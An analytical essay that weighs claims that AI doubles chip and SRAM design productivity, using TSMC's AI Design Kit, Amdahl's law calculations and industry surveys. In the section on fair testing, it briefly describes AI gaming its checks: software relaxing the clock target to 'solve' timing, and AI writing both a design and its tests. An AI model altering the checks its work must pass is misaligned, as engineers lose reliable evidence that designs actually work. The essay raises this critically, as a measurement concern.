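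For larger projects, TSMC proposes an orchestration agent that runs on the customer's computers. It would coordinate specialised agents for the power grid, timing, congestion and rule violations, and change the tool settings after each run. Layout-repair agents use the same cycle of editing and checking, but this system would apply it to a whole block. Faisal notes that TSMC hasn't shown a chip going from specification to manufacture without human involvement, and that the kit doesn't cover architecture or logic design.

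Faisal incorrectly dates the demonstration to Friday 27 November. TSMC's *Global OIP Ecosystem Events* (2026) lists the workshop for 24 November at the Hilton Munich Airport, and TSMC's events calendar gives the same date. The mistake probably arose because several news articles about the kit came out on the 27th, including Shilov's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026).

The time savings are forecasts that, by Faisal's account, come from a September interview with Aveek Sarkar, a TSMC director who manages its partnerships. Sarkar expected the kit to raise productivity three to five times in digital design and up to six times in analog and radio design, and to cut a typical development cycle from about 18 months to 12 or less. Design & Reuse published the opening of the interview on 28 September, but it has no figures, so the cut to 12 months rests on Faisal's second-hand report.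 At the workshop, TSMC gave no measured reduction in development time, no gains in power, performance or area, and no release date.

The forecasts are at least compatible. If higher productivity shortened the work in proportion, a threefold gain on nine of the 18 months would save six months, as would a fivefold gain on seven and a half, with the rest of the schedule unchanged. But an agent that only replaced some weeks of script writing would save far less, so most of the saving would have to come from fewer or shorter design runs.

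TSMC argues for the kit much as Chang argues for AI in memory design. It counts 2.3 times as many design rules on N3P as on N5, 3.1 times as many on N2P and 3.6 times as many on A14. These ratios support Chang's point about complex rules, although the increase from N2P to A14 is only 16%. TSMC also reports 4.6 times as many standard cells as on N5, presumably meaning types of cell in its libraries.

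Customers can now start trying such agents on real A14 designs. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, reported on 26 November that version 0.9 of the ordinary process design kit was available, a sign that the process is generally ready for design work. Synopsys (2026) announced in April that agents in Fusion Compiler, its placement and routing software, improved productivity and PPA on A14, but the announcement's summary has no figures. TSMC intends to keep the AI Design Kit proprietary, which is understandable because the kit contains its own process knowledge. However, this could make it harder to move a design to another foundry, because the customer's agents would lose the guidance they had relied on.

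Rapidus plans to use agents more broadly than TSMC does. Its Raads software, which Koki Tsurusaki presented in Chang's course, is meant to let agents make and carry out decisions at each stage of design, verification and optimisation. TSMC's kit covers only physical implementation and relies on agents from other companies. Rapidus also wants to feed data on variation in its machines and wafers back into the design, so that an agent could, in principle, move or resize part of the design because of a problem in the factory. Raads was still under development in May, and Tsurusaki's abstract includes no time savings or test results. Rapidus doesn't plan mass production before 2027, so it has far fewer finished designs to learn from than TSMC.

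### How a bad placement shows itself

Routing problems usually appear first in the congestion map, where the channels between macros fill up before the rest of the block. If the engineer goes ahead anyway, the routing software routes wires around the congested channels. A large gap between estimated and actual wire length suggests that this has happened. When no detour is possible, the software may leave wires too close together or touching, which appears as rule violations.

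Slack is the time available minus the time needed, so a timing error appears as negative slack. In the earlier example, a macro with 2 millimetres of wire to its logic needs 217 + 500 + 30 + 300 = 1,047 picoseconds, so the slack is −47 picoseconds. The designer would have to slow the clock to about 955 MHz, speed up the logic or move the macro. Software can often recover some of the time by using larger gates, but these take more power and area, so a bad floorplan can meet its timing target and still waste energy.

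These symptoms can mislead an agent that handles only one of them. If a channel is too narrow, a violation-repair agent may spend many runs moving wires inside it without success. Fixing the problem requires moving a macro, which invalidates much of the placement and wiring done after it was placed. An orchestration agent would need to detect when local repairs have stopped helping, and TSMC has published no test of that ability.

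Good results on one chip are also a limited guide to results on the next. A network trained on TPU blocks has learned mostly from regular arrays of multipliers and buffers, while a phone chip has many unrelated blocks with irregular connections. A different node changes the wire resistance, the number of metal layers and the permitted macro orientations, so the same distance between blocks may no longer meet the timing. Cost weights that suit one design can harm another. A fair test would hold back whole chips from training, preferably from another product family, and compare the results after wiring with those of a commercial placer given the same time.

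Changes to the memory itself can also undo a good placement. Suppose a floorplan has a row of ten macros, each 200 micrometres wide, with 10-micrometre channels between them. If the foundry's final version of the macro is 3% wider than the preliminary outline, the row needs another 60 micrometres, the combined width of six of its nine channels. Software that produces a new floorplan in hours would make such a change much less disruptive for the customer, though the designer would still have to redo the wiring and recheck the timing.

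## Testing the claims that AI doubles productivity and is essential

Chang's claim is about how much a memory team produces overall, but most of the published results cover single steps, such as running fewer simulations, repairing a rule violation or producing a floorplan. Multiplying those gains would exaggerate the total, because each applies to only part of the work.

### The two readings of "at least 2X annually"

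If productivity doubles every year, it reaches 2ⁿ times its starting level after n years. A memory compiler that takes 120 engineer-months at the start would take 60 after one year, 30 after two and 15 after three. If AI instead doubles productivity only once, the compiler would still take 60 engineer-months after three years.

The claim that AI doubles productivity could mean a single doubling or a doubling every year. Both readings predict the same figure for the first year, so TSMC would need at least two years of records to tell them apart. After three years they differ by a factor of four.

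Higher productivity also doesn't necessarily mean faster delivery. Chang describes a problem of late delivery but promises a gain in productivity. If a team does the same work with half as many people, its customers get the memory no sooner. Some of the waiting time is also fixed. If a project takes 12 months, including four to make and measure a test chip, halving the other eight months brings the total down to eight, so delivery is only 1.5 times faster. TSMC similarly forecasts that its AI Design Kit will make productivity three to six times higher but shorten the development cycle by only about a third.

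### What a fair test needs

Testing whether AI doubles productivity requires a defined unit of output. "IP" could mean a macro, a compiler or a version of either for another node. Counting releases would mislead, because TSMC kept N2U compatible with existing N2 designs. A team that released each N2 compiler again for N2U, with few changes, would double its count without any AI. Engineer-hours per compiler, for a fixed specification on a new node, would be a better measure.

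The baseline matters just as much. The first compiler on a node usually takes longer than the third, because the team is still learning the process and the foundry is still revising its models. If TSMC compared its first N2 compiler, built without AI, with its third, built with AI, productivity would probably rise even if AI did not help.

The two designs must also be equally good. A team can finish early by leaving wider timing margins, or by accepting a 5.7-sigma bitcell where the old team required six. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, notes that software could "solve" a timing problem by relaxing the clock target, and argues that an AI system should not be able to change the checks its work must pass. This is a practical concern. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, by university researchers and chip designers at Meta, report many cases in which AI wrote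 both a design and its tests, jobs that engineers have long kept separate.

Finally, the test has to include computing costs and the time spent checking AI's work. Suppose AI cuts the work on the compiler from 120 engineer-months to 60, but engineers spend another 10 checking the results and the computing costs as much as 10 more. The total is then equivalent to 80 engineer-months, so productivity rises by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.

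Checking can also become a bottleneck. If agents produce 200 layout versions a day and each needs six hours of extraction and simulation, a team with 40 software licences can check only 160 of them. The team then has to discard 40 versions unchecked each day or buy more licences.

Wang proposes measuring the time from a request for a change until a reviewer accepts the result under criteria fixed in advance. Attempts that run out of time stay in the data, so a team can't improve its average by dropping its failures. Wang would also report human effort, computing costs, remaining defects, and the design's power, performance and area. For a new SRAM, the measurement should probably continue until a test chip passes.

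TSMC could run such a test with few projects, because a doubling is a large effect. It could randomly assign four of eight similar compilers to teams with AI and the other four to teams without. If engineer-hours normally vary by about 30% between comparable projects, a true doubling would produce a difference of about 3.3 standard errors.

### Amdahl's law

The limit on what AI can do for a whole project comes from the work it doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall gain is

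S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it is about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time, the gain could not exceed 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times.

By the formula, doubling productivity every year is much harder than doubling it once. A fourfold gain after two years is possible only if less than 25% of the work is left untouched. That limit falls to 12.5% for an eightfold gain after three years and to about 3% for a 32-fold gain after five.

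Here is an invented division of 100 hours of work on an SRAM, with invented speed-ups:

| Work | Hours before | Speed-up | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and rule violations | 35 | 4× | 8.75 |
| Choosing and sizing the circuit | 15 | 3× | 5 |
| Timing and power models | 15 | 2.4× | 6.25 |
| Estimating failure rates | 10 | 2× | 5 |
| Measuring and debugging test chips | 15 | none | 15 |
| Specification, meetings and reviews | 10 | none | 10 |
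| Total | 100 | 2× | 50 |

Doubling productivity once requires only moderate gains on four kinds of work. If the AI then became twice as fast at those four, the total would fall only from 50 hours to 37.5, a further productivity gain of a third. The 25 hours of work that the AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain to fourfold.

For productivity to keep doubling, AI would have to take over new kinds of work as well as get faster at the work it already does. That could happen, since agents can already write test scripts and draft specifications, and the underlying models are improving quickly. Wang notes that the formula is an argument "against a faulty extrapolation, not against broad AI productivity gains", since the share of work that AI speeds up can grow. But someone still has to agree on the specification with customers and find out why a real chip fails, and five years of doubling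 would leave almost no time for either.

Lee and colleagues say that there is no published data on how chip designers spend their time, so they use a 2019 Microsoft study of 5,928 software developers. Coding, fixing bugs, testing, reviewing code and writing documentation took up 44% of the developers' time. Doing all of that ten times faster would make them only 1.66 times as productive overall. Memory designers may well spend a larger share of their time on work that software can do, such as drawing layouts, in which case they could gain more.

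Vendors' large speedup figures also shrink when applied to a whole project. Wang mentions Synopsys's claim of reaching validated RTL, the code that describes a chip's logic, up to 50 times faster. If that task took 20% of a project, a 50-fold speedup would make the whole project 1.24 times faster.

### How far the doubts about analog design apply to SRAM

The share of SRAM design that AI can speed up depends partly on how well it handles analog circuits. In the VLSI Symposium programme, Boris Murmann said designers had made limited use of earlier automation because analog work is "unstructured and intricate". His lecture was about the obstacles to overcome before AI can do this work well.

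Mike Shuo-Wei Chen of the University of Southern California lectured in the same course on the "opportunities and limitation" of AI assistants for analog design. Chen wrote that people have traditionally seen analog design as an art and done most of it by hand. He was more hopeful than Murmann, though, noting that software can now generate some analog blocks more easily. He planned to use design examples and prototype chips to show where the methods work and where they don't. Neither abstract includes a measurement or mentions SRAM.

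"Intricate" fairly describes sense amplifiers, write-assist circuits and read timing. They depend on small voltages and closely matched transistors, and rerouting a wire can ruin them even if it breaks no design rule. "Unstructured" fits SRAM much less well. The array is one of the most regular structures on a chip, and designers use the same few types of circuit around it from node to node. The goals, such as read delay and failure rate, are also numerical, so software can score each attempt. Murmann's doubts therefore apply to part of the work around the array, but hardly to the array itself.

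Analog circuits could still take enough layout time to reduce the overall gain. Suppose they account for 15 of the 35 layout hours in the table and AI can't help with them. Layout then takes 20 hours instead of 8.75, and the overall gain falls from 2x to 1.6x. That assumption may be too pessimistic for late 2026, since AI agents have drawn small amplifiers that passed every check, but nobody has published a comparable test on the sense amplifiers of an advanced SRAM.

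### Measurements of productivity

No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how AI affects the productivity of memory designers. The recent evidence on chip design in general consists of surveys, case studies and interviews.

The largest survey is about functional verification, which is checking that a chip's logic does what its specification requires. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on ASICs and other integrated circuits. The other 284 worked on FPGAs, chips whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of them reported using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work.

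The participants most often named higher productivity and faster debugging as benefits. These are their own impressions, and nobody timed the work. Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, also counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the figures don't isolate the effect of language models.

The same participants reported poor results. According to Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of those working on ASICs and other integrated circuits said their first manufactured version succeeded, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most projects were behind schedule. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported that 75% were already late in the previous survey, up from about two-thirds historically.

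Siemens EDA warns against naming any single cause for these figures, because chips have also become more complex, with more processors, software and security requirements. That complexity could easily hide a benefit from AI, so the figures don't show that AI is unhelpful or harmful. The figures are also weak evidence about memory design, because a chip can fail for some other reason even when its memory macro works perfectly.

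*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026), a more detailed case study, describes a complete encryption system, tested on real hardware, for which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the circuit code. Candidate designs had to pass a human review before tests compared their output byte by byte with a reference program. Agents that reviewed the main design assumptions caught at least one that was wrong. The study is good evidence that AI can contribute to a whole project, but it doesn't include a similar project done without AI, which would be needed to measure the time saved.

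Two other studies describe difficulties but do not measure speed. *Controlling Context* (2025) reports interviews with 17 engineers who used generative AI in work related to chip design. They described inaccurate answers and a wide range of other problems. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a training programme in AI-assisted chip design. The field is hard to enter because students must learn hardware languages, verification and design software before they can produce a physical design.

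The closest thing to an experiment in hardware design is *The Power of Large Language Models for Wireless Communication System Development* (2023), in which volunteers did three tasks in the hardware language Verilog and were graded on time and code quality. Among the undergraduates, 22 worked without a GPT model and five with one. With only five people, one unusually good student could change the average a lot. The models are also long out of date, and the tasks involved no transistor sizing or layout.

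Wang cites a randomised software trial as finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. Those tools are far behind today's, and writing software differs from designing SRAM, so the result is weak evidence against Chang. It's a better reason to time the work, since producing code faster didn't make those developers faster overall.

### What TSMC and other companies have said

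L.C. Lu, the TSMC vice president in charge of its design platform, supports Chang in general terms. According to Nenni's account of a talk by Lu, TSMC and its software partners are using agents to improve block placement, routing and performance, with gains in productivity and design quality. Nenni gives no productivity figure and describes no use of AI for memory.

Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, sounded much less enthusiastic at a forum with students in Taipei on 15 September. 凤凰网's *台积电COO：AI像三岁超人，在尖端芯片设计上不太实用* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, quotes Mii as comparing AI to a three-year-old superman, very powerful but unaware of the damage it can do. Mii also said that TSMC didn't currently find AI very useful for creating the next generation of semiconductor technology. Problems such as a lack of high-performance equipment are holding back the A14 and A10 processes,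 and AI can't help with them.

This contradicts Chang less directly than it seems to. The Chinese headline refers to advanced chip design, but the processes Mii named are manufacturing technologies. Developing them involves working with machines and materials and waiting for wafers. Chang's team works mostly with software that returns a result in seconds or hours, which gives AI far more chances to try something and correct it.

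Mii's remarks on trust are more relevant to memory. Monica Chen (2026) reports in *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* that one of the forum's subjects was how reliable AI is for making decisions. In the remarks that 凤凰网 relays, Mii said that AI can't tell right from wrong but did not elaborate. An SRAM team could sensibly let AI propose a transistor size or a layout but rely on engineers and independent checks to decide whether to release it. Those reviews take time, and AI doesn't speed them up.

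Mii was also worried about leaks of research data. 李 writes in *研发作用有限？台积电高管：AI只是"三岁超人"，强大却不辨是非* that TSMC sets a high bar for giving AI access to its core data. A new node's bitcell, transistor models and design rules are among a foundry's most confidential information, and an agent that designs SRAM needs all three. TSMC could run AI models on its own computers, but it might then lose access to some of the strongest ones.

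Samsung, a rival foundry to TSMC, is under similar pressure. Chiang (2026), in *Samsung expands SRAM, IP to speed chip development*, reports that its customers want faster development because AI chips now replace each other so quickly. Samsung is responding with more memory design options, IP and development tools. The report supports Chang's point that customers are in a hurry, but it isn't evidence about AI, because a larger choice of finished memories saves customers time however Samsung designs them.

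Aman Joshi's lecture, right after Chang's, comes closer to supporting the claim. It was about how engineers at SanDisk, which makes flash memory, have used AI to speed up chip design. The lecture is good evidence that another memory company uses AI for design, but Joshi's abstract includes no measure of the gain.

Winbond's and SK hynix's talks at the symposium were about manufacturing, so they don't directly support the claims about memory design. Dongyean Oh of SK hynix gave a talk with "Enhancing Productivity" in its title, but it was about virtual manufacturing, which simulates the factory's process steps to reduce the number of experiments on wafers. Such work could help an SRAM team indirectly by settling a process earlier, so that the team redesigns less. But it could also bring the next node forward and leave the team with less time.

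### Three meanings of "essential"

Whether AI is essential to memory design depends on whether "essential" means that AI is useful, that teams need it to keep their present schedules, or that nobody could design the memory without it.

There is strong evidence that AI is useful in memory design, whether or not it doubles productivity. Learned models have reduced the number of simulations needed for several steps of SRAM design, and agents have repaired most of the rule violations in a test below 2 nanometres.

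The claim about schedules depends on how fast the work grows. If the work doubles with each node and a new node arrives every two years, the same team has to become about 41% more productive each year (a factor of √2) to keep up. If productivity doubled every year, it would rise fourfold per node, and half the team could do the next node's work. A one-time doubling would offset the added work of only one node, and the team would fall behind on the one after that.

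But the work may not double. TSMC says N2's SRAM is only 1.1 times as dense as the previous node's, with a bitcell no smaller than N5's. By TSMC's counts, N2P has about 35% more design rules than N3P, and A14 has about 16% more than N2P. If the work grew by 35% every two years, productivity would have to rise by only 16% a year to keep up. Rule counts are a crude guide because one complicated rule can cause more trouble than ten simple ones. Simulation may also grow faster than the number of rules, but computers do much of that extra work.

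Some of the growth could be met without AI, because simulators and processors get faster and teams reuse more of their earlier work. Wang gives an example with made-up figures in which generating a design takes 20 hours, checking it takes 70 and coordination takes 10. Making generation 20 times faster reduces the total from 100 hours to 81. If the team can also safely keep three-quarters of its earlier checks after a change by adding four hours of bookkeeping, the total drops to 32.5. The second improvement is much larger, and it requires good records of what depends on what, but not necessarily AI. An SRAM team that resimulates a whole compiler after every revision might gain a lot from it.

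More staff could do the rest. *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* describes hiring as the usual way to get more done. Suppose improvements other than AI raise productivity by 10% a year:

| Growth in work | Growth in staff needed | Team of 50 after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% per two-year node | 29% a year | 137 |
| 35% per two-year node | 6% a year | 62 |

A growing foundry could probably find 12 more designers in four years, but finding 87 would be much harder. *From Prompts to Silicon* warns that semiconductor jobs could go unfilled by 2030, and Lee and colleagues note that chip engineers are so specialised that they can't easily move between roles. Training new designers also takes up experienced designers' time. AI could therefore be essential to TSMC's schedule if the work doubles with each node, but probably isn't if the work grows as slowly as the rule counts do.

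Foundries delivered SRAM for decades before language models existed, so there is little support for the idea that nobody could design it without AI. TSMC credits the density of its 2-nanometre SRAM to design-technology co-optimisation, in which circuit designers and process engineers adjust their work to suit each other's. This gives no reason to think the design depended on AI, though the team may still have used some.

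Estimating six-sigma failure rates is the best candidate for a task that people can't do without AI, because random simulation would take far too long. Yet in 2008 Dolecek and colleagues made such estimates practical with importance sampling, a statistical method that needs no learned model. Singhee and Rutenbar's statistical blockade, from 2007, does use a trained classifier. If that counts as AI, some memory designers have arguably relied on AI for almost 20 years, but that would be no reason to expect productivity to start doubling now.
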